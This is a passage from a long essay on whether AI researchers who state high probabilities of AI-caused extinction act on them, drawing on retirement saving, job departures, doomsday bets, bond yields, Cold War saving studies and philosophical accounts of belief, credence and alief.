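How people value their own safety in everyday decisions supports Jones's figure, at least for small risks. But people may reasonably be more careful with humanity than with themselves. Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people see the first as worse. Growiec and Prettner point out that a person who dies can leave children behind, while extinction leaves nobody. They also warn that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide for everyone and seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

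The two papers disagree much less about spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even with γ at 1, which justifies taking far more risk than their main case does. That figure is hard to take literally, but like Jones they conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. So an expert can believe AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, want its development to continue, and still have strong reasons to support much more safety work.

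### Planning for a normal future

Most people will not calculate γ before deciding what to do with their savings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, offered simpler guidance in a 2023 post, *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He thought AI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it soon without solving some extremely hard problems. Yet his main advice was that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for people with a very high p(doom).

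He tells readers to keep saving most, but not all, of what they normally would for retirement. This advice fits the calculations for a 10% or 25% risk by 2100, and roughly fits those for a 10% risk per decade if γ is 2. It doesn't fit a 50% risk per decade, for which the standard equation gives an optimal saving rate of zero for years.

thezvi has reasons for saving that the equation leaves out. He thinks of it as building up assets, which could be useful in a strange future as well as a normal one. Someone who suddenly needs the money can get it within about a week by emptying a US retirement account, at the cost of income tax and a 10% penalty. A person who saved and later became convinced that the end was near would therefore lose only part of the money. Someone who hadn't saved and turned out to be wrong would have no such easy way back.

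He also advises against large debts, except for a mortgage. A worried person who takes out a loan due in 2033 must either prepare to repay it or face serious trouble if the world survives. Preparing to repay uses up much of the extra money they hoped to spend. He does not think even Yudkowsky's view justifies borrowing heavily, unless the person has a very good use for the money. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI by 2050 and thought it would almost certainly kill everyone, but he was unsure when it would arrive, and the loan might well come due first.

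The equation also holds only if people can enjoy money spent now just as much while neglecting the future, which thezvi doubts. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month but feels empty after a few years, and that having no plans for a normal future makes people anxious. Living this way can also hurt those who love them and make it harder to admit a mistake. He does recommend small changes, such as not waiting quite as long to do the things one most wants to do. He also advises having children, for much the same reason he later gave in his review of *The AI Doc*.

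Some of this depends on a normal future being reasonably likely. In 2023 he could point to several ways it might happen, such as AI systems running out of training data and no longer improving, or regulation keeping them from changing much. On a later copy of the post, a reader complained that this part no longer seemed to apply. If the reader is right, the case for ordinary retirement saving is weaker, though the case for having some assets in an unpredictable world may be stronger.

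thezvi makes an exception for people whose actions affect the danger. They should work out what their efforts could achieve, and for a very small number of them he would even reconsider his advice about having children. He warns that most people who go into AI to help end up making it more capable and the situation worse. For an expert at an AI company, the estimate of extinction therefore bears much more on what they do at work than on whether they contribute to a pension.

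## Whether people act on the probabilities they state

Premise (4) is that the experts live like other people. This suggests they are insincere only if their estimates should have changed how they live. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 should barely change how much someone saves, while a 50% chance within a decade should make them stop saving for years. So an ordinary life is weak evidence that a typical surveyed researcher is insincere, but stronger evidence that someone who expects catastrophe soon is.

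### Skipping the pension

Some of the people with the bleakest views act on them. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong (2025) reported that Nate Soares does not pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a related reason. He expects that by the time he could draw on such savings, machines will do all the work, if people are still here at all. Someone who expected automation to make everyone rich would have the same reason not to save, so his answer doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

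In the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher at a party in London said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the tax advantages, because they all doubted they would need it. He said cheerfully that he and his colleagues were "not super hopeful". If the story is right, these people stayed cheerful but limited their pension saving, roughly the opposite of what critics suspect. The story comes from another guest, who later wrote it down on the Effective Altruism Forum and described their memory as "so so".

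Several readers of that post replied that they still paid into their pensions. One joked that people who work on preventing global catastrophes could think of the money as a performance bonus. Another, in Australia, came to regret every dollar in their retirement fund after Google and OpenAI announced new models in early 2024. Feynman and Shapira, who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 43% and 50% respectively, both save for old age.

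Whether someone saves for retirement is a poor test of whether they believe their stated probability of AI catastrophe. In the US, retirement accounts reduce taxes and protect money from creditors in a bankruptcy, and colleges often ignore them when deciding how much financial aid to give, so someone who doubts they will live to 65 may still want one. A person in their twenties who saves nothing may just have other uses for the money.

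The best-known story of this kind is about fear of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, the think tank where analysts worked out American nuclear strategy. thezvi repeats it in his advice to the worried, writing that RAND's employees paid nothing into their pensions because they thought they would be dead before they needed the money. The story goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* confirms that he did not pay into RAND's "extremely generous" plan. But in his memoir, Ellsberg describes only two people who stayed out, himself and Alain Enthoven, who were both in their late twenties and the youngest members of their department.

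Ellsberg's belief changed his work more than his finances. In his first summer at RAND he worked seventy-hour weeks, and he told his old Harvard adviser that he would gladly work there without pay. He thought the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four. He had acted consistently on a belief that was badly wrong. He died in June 2023, more than sixty years after turning down the pension (RAND, 2023).

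### Leaving, staying and joining

Job choices are harder to interpret than savings because people with similar fears can have good reasons to make opposite choices. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October 2026. That month Yoshua Bengio called on staff who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board despite his own fears about losing control of AI.

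A job choice is better evidence of belief when the person gives something up to make it, as Coxon did by resigning. Staying in a well-paid job is weaker evidence, because an employee who believed in a 10% risk and hoped to reduce it would look the same from outside as one who had never believed the number. Most people at these companies who worry about AI have stayed. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* far outnumber the staff publicly known to have resigned over safety in 2026, but their signatures don't show whether they have ever considered leaving.

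Leaving can also be a way to feel better. A doctoral student in machine learning at a London university told the forum author in 2021 that he thought AI would kill him, and that he felt lonely and a bit crazy because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

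Researchers have much better data on how people behaved during the Cold War. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly of American adults, dating back to 1945. In the surveys she cites, respondents put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average in Pittsburgh and one-half in Chicago. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

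If the Pittsburgh respondents had an average of forty years left to live, a one-third chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes works out to about 1% a year. That is almost the same as a 10% chance within a decade, so these ordinary Americans were living with a stated risk comparable to the AI risk that made Hubinger's post so alarming.

Fiske writes that "most people do nothing" about the threat of nuclear war. Most did not write to politicians, join or fund campaigns, or sign petitions. 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, but that only required answering a survey. She adds that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, whatever the issue, and that she found no evidence that they expected their efforts to make a difference.

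The actions she counted were political campaigning and preparations for survival. Saving less is different, because a person can do it alone and without any hope of preventing the war. The economist Joel Slemrod thought fear of nuclear war might explain some of the changes in Americans' saving since 1945. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he measured that fear by the amount of press coverage of nuclear war and by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Americans saved less when there was more coverage or the clock was closer to midnight. Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive, and with data from only one country it is hard to rule out other changes that happened at the same time.

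Gallup's affiliates asked people around the world to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared the share who answered 5 or more with private saving in twenty rich countries from 1981 to 1984. In the US, 54.5% answered 5 or more, the highest share of the twenty, and private saving was 9.6% of income. In Italy, 28.4% did, and private saving was 19.5%. But Sweden's saving rate was about as low as that of the US, at 9.5%, although only 30.3% of Swedes answered 5 or more.

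After adjusting for income growth, the age of the population and public pensions, Slemrod found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of fearful people went with a saving rate 4.1 points lower. The result held when he left out the US, but it became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant when he weighted all countries equally instead of giving large ones more weight.

The effect is also too large to believe. The twenty countries saved about 15% of income on average. If a tenth of the population became frightened and stopped saving, the national rate would fall by about 1.5 points. For it to fall by 4.1 points, each frightened person would have to go from saving 15% of their income to spending 26% more than they earned. The rest of the population might also have become more nervous, which would account for some of the gap, but much of the difference between countries probably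 has other causes.

The end of the Cold War makes the figure look even less plausible. In late 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of world war within ten years, and by 1989 only 29% did. If Slemrod's estimate applied to changes over time, the American saving rate should have risen by about nine points. Instead, household saving gradually declined. Other changes, such as how easily people could borrow, also affected saving, but they would have had to offset a very large increase.

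Studies of individuals avoid some of these problems because people in one country share the same interest rates and pension system. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save at all, and the link remained after adjustment for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. An earlier study by Russett and Miles Lackey had found no consistent link across countries, but among Americans who saved something, the more fearful saved less.

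These are the best signs that ordinary people let a stated fear of catastrophe affect their financial decisions. But they are still correlations, and someone who cares little about the future might both save less and be more willing to tell an interviewer that war is coming. Fiske mentions early survey work on people she calls hedonists, who think the prospect of nuclear war justifies enjoying themselves now. They gave nuclear war a high probability but reported only moderate worry. Such a person might save very little without looking frightened.

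### Five dollars before doomsday

The Christian broadcaster Harold Camping predicted on his network, Family Radio, that the end of the world would begin on May 21, 2011. To test whether his followers acted on this belief, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. For comparison, the economists made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had not accepted Camping's date.

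The sample was only a few dozen people, but the two groups differed sharply. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 later. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modest increase, so it is unlikely that everyone simply doubted the researchers would pay.

Someone who turns down $500 only because the world may end must put the chance of that above 99%, since even a 1% chance of collecting $500 is worth $5. But Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people may want because of the rewards they expect from it, as in Pascal's wager. On that view, even a believer with private doubts could have refused the later payment, because accepting it might have felt like betting against God. Either way, these believers were willing to lose money over their stated beliefs.

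The same method would be hard to use on AI experts. Someone who could earn 3% a year above inflation should want about $134 in ten years instead of $100 now. If they also saw a 10% chance of extinction before then, they should want about $149. An economist would have to separate that $15 difference from the effects of all the other reasons people have for wanting money sooner. Camping's followers were much easier to study because they were nearly certain of their prediction, and it named a specific date.

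thezvi makes a similar point about demands that worried people prove their sincerity. If someone says the world is definitely ending soon, it is fair to check whether they are living accordingly. If they say only that it might end and nobody knows when, most normal behavior still makes sense, and he thinks the demand becomes a "gotcha". He also warns that wanting to satisfy such critics is a very bad reason to burn one's bridges.

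### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on human extinction cannot collect the winnings. Bryan Caplan, the economist who coined "missing mood", gets around this by having the optimist pay first. He explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the pessimist has extra money to spend before the predicted end, and repays a larger sum if the prediction is wrong.

Caplan, who called the worry about AI "fanciful" (Caplan, 2017), made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world does not count as ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would lose even if machines had taken permanent control of them.

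Yudkowsky's bet is weak evidence of what he believes, because it is also a loan. He gets $100 now and pays $200 in 2030 if the world survives. Ignoring interest, he should want the bet only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the world won't survive. But doubling in thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could borrow $100 elsewhere at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and in either case he would owe nothing if everyone were dead. So the ordinary loan would be better for him whether he put the chance of doom at 1% or 99%.

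Caplan's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. If the world ends, he loses his $100, but he would have lost it in the bank too. So he could sensibly accept a good rate of interest even if he shared some of Yudkowsky's fears. With so little at stake, both men may also have cared more about making a public commitment than about the money.

Greg Colbourn, an entrepreneur who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has staked more. He accepted $250 from Caplan on similar terms. In a larger bet with him, a skeptic who put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million gave €10,000 to PauseAI in spring 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe the skeptic €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

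Colbourn's terms are equivalent to interest of about 21% a year above inflation, for less than four years. He said the only other loans he could get, secured against cryptocurrency, cost about 10% before adjusting for inflation, though the rate could rise and he might lose his collateral. So he was probably paying much more than he had to, which is hard to explain unless he doubts he will have to repay the money or wanted publicity for PauseAI.

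His choice also fits his stated numbers. He thought human-level AI was at most five years away and gave it a 90% chance of causing doom. If it was equally likely to arrive at any point in those five years and doom followed at once, the chance of doom before the end of 2027 was about 66%, above the 50% at which the bet breaks even for someone with no cheaper way to raise the money.

A bet about something other than extinction can pay out normally. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll that economic growth would become very fast, and two others staked $25,000 each against $100,000 on the same terms. At those odds, someone betting on fast growth should think they have at least a 20% chance of winning. MacAskill should want a somewhat higher chance, because if he wins, he will probably live in a much richer world where $40,000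 matters less to him.

Pessimists could similarly bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers. If they won, they would probably have longer to enjoy the money. But such a bet would mostly measure their views on politics.

### What interest rates can show

Bond markets offer a way to look at far more money. Rearranging the equation for saving gives the interest rate at which people are content with how they divide their spending between now and later:

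interest rate = impatience + own risk of death + risk of extinction + γ × growth in spending per year

If everyone came to expect a 50% chance of extinction within a decade, they would want to spend sooner, and borrowers would have to offer interest rates about 6.9 percentage points higher to attract lenders. Expecting to be richer has a similar effect. If γ is 2, expecting growth of 5% a year instead of 2% raises rates by six percentage points. Expecting either catastrophe or faster growth from AI should therefore raise interest rates.

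Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning in 2023, when long-term interest rates were low, with 30-year US government bonds paying less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone in the next few decades, or the market was badly wrong.

The argument from interest rates works well against the idea that most investors privately expect doom soon. It can't rule out smaller fears, because a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 would raise rates by only 0.14 percentage points, and ordinary economic news often moves them by more than that in a day or two.

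Traders also have little reason to correct interest rates that don't reflect the risk of extinction. Someone who expects doom could borrow heavily at today's rates and hope to profit when other people become frightened and rates rise. thezvi doesn't think this is a good plan, and points out that it works only if other traders recognize the danger while there is still time to spend the gains. So interest rates could stay low even if a well-informed minority were right to be afraid.

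The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or gave less weight to extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. However, the study covered few releases, and other news may have moved yields in the same weeks.

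AI experts own only a tiny share of the world's bonds, so interest rates would be much the same whether or not a few thousand researchers acted on their own estimates. Rates could still show that investors as a whole are not worried.

### A survey nobody has done

No published survey seems to have asked AI experts both for their p(doom) and about their savings, children or job changes. Such questions would be easy to add to the next large survey, but it would be hard to get enough answers to detect a difference in behavior, at least for the most common estimates.

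In the earlier example of a 35-year-old with γ at 2, a 10% risk by 2100 lowers the ideal saving rate from 26.6% to 25.5% of pay. If other factors typically move people's saving rates about ten percentage points from the average, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people who see no risk and 1,300 who see a 10% risk to have a good chance of detecting that gap. Together, the two groups would include nearly as many people as answered the 2023 survey of AI authors. A risk of 10% every decade lowers the ideal rate to 18.5%, so about 25 people in each group would be enough.

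Asking experts about their savings would be a better test of whether they act on their estimates than asking about children, because it is much less clear how a high estimate should affect the decision to have a child. Questions about work would be useful if they asked what people had given up, such as unvested shares or a better-paid job, and whether they gave it up because of the danger from AI.

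The few people who expect a catastrophe within ten years are the most likely to show a clear effect in their behavior. Soares and Colbourn appear to act on what they say, but they are public figures who have made AI risk a large part of their lives, and others with equally high estimates may behave differently. Many more researchers say 5% or 10% without giving a date. There are not even good anecdotes about how they behave, and nobody knows whether they save less money than colleagues who say zero.

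## How a sincere belief can fail to guide action

People often fail to act on what they sincerely believe. So if a survey found that AI experts act less worried than their estimates call for, the experts might still believe those estimates, though critics would say they never did.

A 10% risk gives people little reason to change most of their private choices, so the clearest test is someone whose choices affect the danger. An example would be a researcher at an AI company who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. Every few months they choose a new project, and some of the options would make the company's systems safer, but the danger never affects which one they choose. Philosophers have several explanations of how this person could be sincere, though the reason for their choices may also be less flattering, such as a good salary.

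### Taking survival for granted

People can believe something outright and also have a credence in it. When they reason from the outright belief, they treat it as true and attach no probability to it. Someone with a 90% credence that humanity will survive the decade may simply believe that it will, and plan accordingly.

Philosophers disagree about how outright belief relates to credence. On the threshold view, believing something outright means having a credence in it above a certain level. Someone with a 90% credence that humanity will survive believes it will if the level is 85%, but not if it is 95%. In some versions, the level rises with the stakes, so people count as believing something only if they are confident enough to act as if it were true.

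In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011; final version 2014), Ross and Schroeder argue against both versions. One reason they give is that someone who believes a falsehood is wrong, whereas someone who only gave it a 99% probability can reply that they took no stand and had allowed for the 1% chance that it was false.

In their own account, believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true, but that tendency is overridden when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. In their example, a friend has told Sarah that the fridge holds a peanut butter sandwich on the left, tuna in the middle and almond butter on the right. When a guest without allergies asks for almond butter, she offers the sandwich on the right. When the guest is her nephew, whom peanut butter would kill, she gives him the tuna, because she can't tell the other two apart by looking.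 Her evidence is the same both times, but she treats the position of the almond butter as settled only with the first guest.

Nobody could make everyday decisions without ignoring some possibilities. Ross and Schroeder describe a man choosing between two trains to return a DVD before the store closes. He ignores the chance that the fare has gone up or that someone will mug him on the way. If he considered every possibility, the store would close before he decided. He also can't first work out which ones are safe to ignore, because that would take just as much thought.

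The shortcut often sacrifices little accuracy. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely rain is at a tennis match but has forgotten which city it is in. They give New York and Boston a 48% chance each and Los Angeles 4%, and put the chance of rain in the three cities at 70%, 90% and 10%, respectively. The full calculation gives a 77.2% chance of rain. Ignoring Los Angeles and averaging the other two gives 80%, which is close enough for deciding whether to bring an umbrella.

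But the shortcut can also leave people with credences that don't add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives five possible venues credences of 50%, 20%, 20%, 5% and 5%. If they ignore the last two and leave the others unchanged, the total is only 90%. Correcting this takes some of the effort that the shortcut was meant to save, and Staffel thinks people may not bother. So a person could sincerely report one set of numbers and reason with a slightly different set.

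For many decisions, ignoring a 10% chance of extinction does no harm. Someone who would choose dentistry over teaching if survival were certain should make the same choice if survival is 90% likely. But a researcher who takes survival for granted will see no value in a project that would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, even though it would save more than 80 million lives in expectation.

One objection is that 10% is far too much to ignore when so many lives are at stake. Ross and Schroeder would probably agree, since on their account the tendency should give way here as it did for Sarah. But it gives way when the person is thinking about the harm a mistake could do. Sarah had her nephew in front of her, while a researcher choosing between two projects has no comparable reminder of extinction. Their account can therefore explain why researchers neglect the risk, but it doesn't justify the neglect.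 It is much less help with Shapira, because people don't treat a 50% chance as a certainty.

To test this explanation, someone could ask researchers to rank possible projects, but first ask half of them how likely they think extinction is. If the other half take survival for granted, the researchers who were asked about extinction should rank safety projects higher than they do.

### Assuming it for the task at hand

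People can also deliberately take something for granted for a particular task, whether or not they believe it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this acceptance. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, describes one of Bratman's examples, in which someone planning a construction project gets a price range from each subcontractor and plans as if every job will cost the top of its range. The planner doesn't believe this, and should use a lower figure if betting on the final bill. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty, but doesn't believe it.

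People can reasonably accept a claim for one task and not for another, and they can choose to accept it for practical reasons that aren't evidence that it's true. Bratman thinks belief differs in both respects. The claims people accept for different tasks also don't have to be consistent with each other.

Shapira seems to be describing acceptance when he says he has to "live for the good 50%". He assumes survival when he raises his children, but not when he argues about AI on his show. Pettit's kind of hope is similar, but it serves to protect a person's resolve, while people can accept things for much more mundane reasons. For example, a manager at an AI company might accept that the world will still be there in five years just because nobody can write a five-year plan otherwise.

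Acceptance may also help people whose credence is a range. Lennertz builds on Sarah Moss's reply to Elga's argument against ranges, which is that people settle on one figure within the range each time they act. Lennertz takes this to mean accepting that figure for the purpose at hand. An expert who puts extinction at 1% to 30% could then accept 1% when taking out a mortgage and 30% when voting on a safety budget, without being dishonest. Moss thinks people usually can't switch figures quickly or easily, so they would seldom refuse both of Elga's bets. But an expert who always settled on the most convenient figure would deserve some suspicion.

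An assumption that suits one task can be reckless in another. The lawyer may assume the client is innocent when defending them in court, but shouldn't when deciding whether to hire them as a babysitter. A researcher may assume humanity will survive when paying into a pension, but not when deciding whether to build a system that could end humanity, because that would assume an answer to the most important question.

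Acceptance should be fairly easy to detect by asking people. Those who are only assuming survival should be able to say so, and they should give the same probability of extinction at work, at home and in a survey.

### Knowing it in one setting and not in another

The researcher may never have chosen to set the danger aside. In a 1982 paper, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that he never used all of them at once.

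Andy Egan has argued that imperfect minds may be better off divided in this way, since a mistake in one fragment is less likely to spread to the others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo add that people may have access to a piece of information for one purpose but not another. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" does.

In the same way, the researcher may think of the 10% when answering a survey but not when a manager asks which project they want. If so, a well-timed question should solve the problem, as the word "dreamt" does. If it doesn't, the problem isn't access to the information.

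Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, objects to the idea that people's beliefs shift with the setting. He imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when her black students say something insightful. He asks what she believes while mowing the lawn, if she believes in equality during debates but not in class. She may also have a racist reaction while sincerely judging it mistaken.

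He thinks people like Juliet are somewhere between believing and not believing. In his view, a belief is a cluster of tendencies to judge, speak, feel and act in certain ways, and people can have some of these tendencies without the others. Another of his characters, Kaipeng, is a Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. A third, Ben, reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but drives toward it the next morning and again the day after. There is no simple yes or no answer to whether such people hold the belief, just as there is none to whether a man who is five foot eleven is tall.

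If Schwitzgebel is right, Yudkowsky and Soares may be partly right that some company leaders don't fully believe their own warnings, even if those leaders are sincere. But calling someone an in-between believer only describes the gap between their words and their conduct, without explaining what caused it. In-between believers in a 10% risk of extinction are also hard to identify, because people have few occasions to show that belief, whereas someone who thinks death is not bad should show it in many situations.

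In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) explains such conflicts with a separate mental state, which she calls alief. One of her examples is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe it will hold, but many are frightened anyway. Their alief is an automatic reaction to seeing the drop, and it combines an impression of great height with fear and an urge to retreat. Someone who sets their watch five minutes fast relies on the same sort of reaction, because seeing the wrong time makes them hurry even though they know the right one.

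Visitors to the Skywalk feel in danger even though they believe they are safe. The reverse would be true of the researcher, who feels safe in an ordinary office despite believing there is a danger.

However, Gendler says that her cases do not involve people discounting an unlikely outcome and hoping for the best. The visitors have no doubt that the glass will hold, whereas the researcher is unsure of survival and may be calm partly because they think it is 90% likely. Alief also explains a flinch or a mood better than it explains the choice of a project, which people usually have time to think about.

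Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is needed. J. Robert Thompson argues that belief and other familiar states can explain these cases without a new category. Schwitzgebel thinks automatic reactions respond to evidence more than Gendler allows. When he starts parking in a new lot, for instance, he may soon walk the right way after work without thinking about it. The best evidence for alief would be vivid material that changed how researchers felt and behaved but did not change their stated estimates of catastrophe. Clarke's videos of AI disasters may have had this effect on him, but he didn't report whether his estimate changed.

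### When the gut catches up

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar conflict in himself. When he first heard about the danger from AI, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He soon took the argument seriously but had trouble imagining the disaster. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked for a time, how to picture AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

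Years later, he tried new language models that were about as good as he had consciously expected, yet part of him was still surprised and became more worried. He thinks this was probably a mistake, because he already had the information behind his gut reaction. He compares it to a terminal diagnosis, which can change how people live even though they always knew they would die. Most people seem to expect at a gut level to go on living, which he notes is hardly evidence that they will. For similar reasons, he now gives less weight to his gut feeling of calm about AI.

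A Bayesian who expects their credence in a danger to rise, on average, as it gets closer has made a mistake. Bayesians hold credences that follow the rules of probability, and revise them as evidence comes in. Their credence today should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. In Carlsmith's example, someone sees an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their credence in doom today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If they say 10% because the model still seems far away, they are ignoring the 80% chance they already give to its being scary smart.

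This mistake could cost them money if bets on doom could pay out. Suppose they wrongly predict that they would put the chance of doom at only 20% after seeing such a model. They agree that, if it appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. This looks like a good deal because they expect to value the ticket at $20 when they sell it. But when the model appears, fear raises their estimate to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

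A Bayesian can foresee that their credence will probably rise, as long as a smaller chance of a larger fall balances it. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will fall to zero. The average is still 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to kill everyone will probably become slightly more worried before they can relax.

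The chance of a large rise in credence is also limited. A Bayesian should think there is at most a 50% chance that their credence will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. By the same rule, a researcher who puts extinction at 10% should think there is at most a 20% chance that they will ever put it at 50%.

Carlsmith thinks that when he estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in a 2021 report, he failed to allow for how afraid he would later be. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would build the kind of AI he was worried about by then, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

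The same reasoning applies to actions. A researcher who expects to leave the company once the danger feels real has a reason to consider leaving now. Feynman's request to stay off AI projects may have been a response to new information, since he says he had thought the danger was remote. But someone who had long believed in the danger and had only just begun to feel it might have made the same request.

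The later fear could also be the mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a phobia of flying, who know they will think a crash is likely once on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. He generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self will have seen more of the evidence, but he admits that this is a judgment call. Goedecke gives more weight to intuition, and so might see no reason to correct a feeling of calm. People also get used to new technology quickly, so some people's gut feelings may never catch up with their beliefs.

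The LEAP panel could test this. Its experts gave a median 10% chance of a global catastrophe if AI progress is rapid. If progress does turn out to be rapid and their median is then 30%, they either learned something else alarming in the meantime or failed to imagine how a world of rapid progress would look to them.

### Belief as a badge of membership

A belief can also help someone belong to a group. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that many people hold religious doctrines differently from ordinary factual beliefs. People who believe a stove is hot act on that belief in every setting, and can't help dropping it when they find the stove is cold. He argued that a religious credence (by which he doesn't mean a probability) guides people mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and is less vulnerable to ordinary evidence. In later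 work he also stressed its role in group identity. Neil Levy has replied that ordinary beliefs can depend on the setting too, so this dependence doesn't show that religious beliefs are a different kind of attitude.

Parts of this could fit people who work on AI safety. They have their own gatherings and vocabulary, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some of them use a high p(doom) to show commitment. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, tribal feeling and status stop people from changing their minds about AI more than respect for their old estimates does.

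The idea that people give high estimates to belong to a group fits most AI researchers badly. The typical respondent to the 2023 survey had no community of worried peers to impress. In Silicon Valley, where "doomer" is a low-status label, anyone who wants to fit in has a reason to give a low number. Feynman changes his estimate when the news changes, as people do with factual beliefs. And a belief that binds a group together can still guide action, as it did when Camping's followers turned down $500. Researchers could test whether membership matters by comparing what the same people say anonymously with what they say in front of others who share their fears.

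### Pay, status and loyalty

The researcher may be very well paid, and may understand the danger perfectly but prefer the money. One employee can do so little to improve their own safety that a selfish person could keep the salary and ignore the danger without contradicting their own estimate of it.

Money could also distort the estimates themselves, since people find it easier to doubt something when believing it would cost them money. If so, employees of AI companies should give lower estimates than people with less at stake. The 2023 survey doesn't show this, as industry and university researchers gave the same median estimate for extremely bad outcomes, but most industry researchers don't work at the companies building the most advanced systems. Hubinger does work at one of those companies, and he gave his high estimate in public.

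Pay and loyalty are more likely to change what people believe about their own role than to change their estimate of the risk. A researcher can admit a 10% risk and keep the job if they also think that their company is the most careful one, or that they do more good inside it than they could outside. These beliefs may be true, but they are much harder to check than a forecast about next year's AI, and colleagues have good reason to encourage them.

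Incentives don't always favor calm, since people at an organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may gain money and standing by taking the danger seriously. Inaction also doesn't require an incentive. Fiske found that most Americans did nothing about nuclear war, though hardly any of them had a salary that depended on it. If pay does keep worried people at AI companies, resignations should cluster just after their shares vest. Coxon, who is only one case, left two months too early to fit that pattern.

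Several of these explanations can be true of the same researcher, who might take survival for granted out of habit and also want to keep the salary. To tell them apart, it helps to look at what each one predicts when circumstances change. (Schwitzgebel's in-between belief is not in the table because it makes no specific prediction about this.)

| Explanation | If the stakes rise | If the expected date nears | If the setting changes |
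|---|---|---|---|
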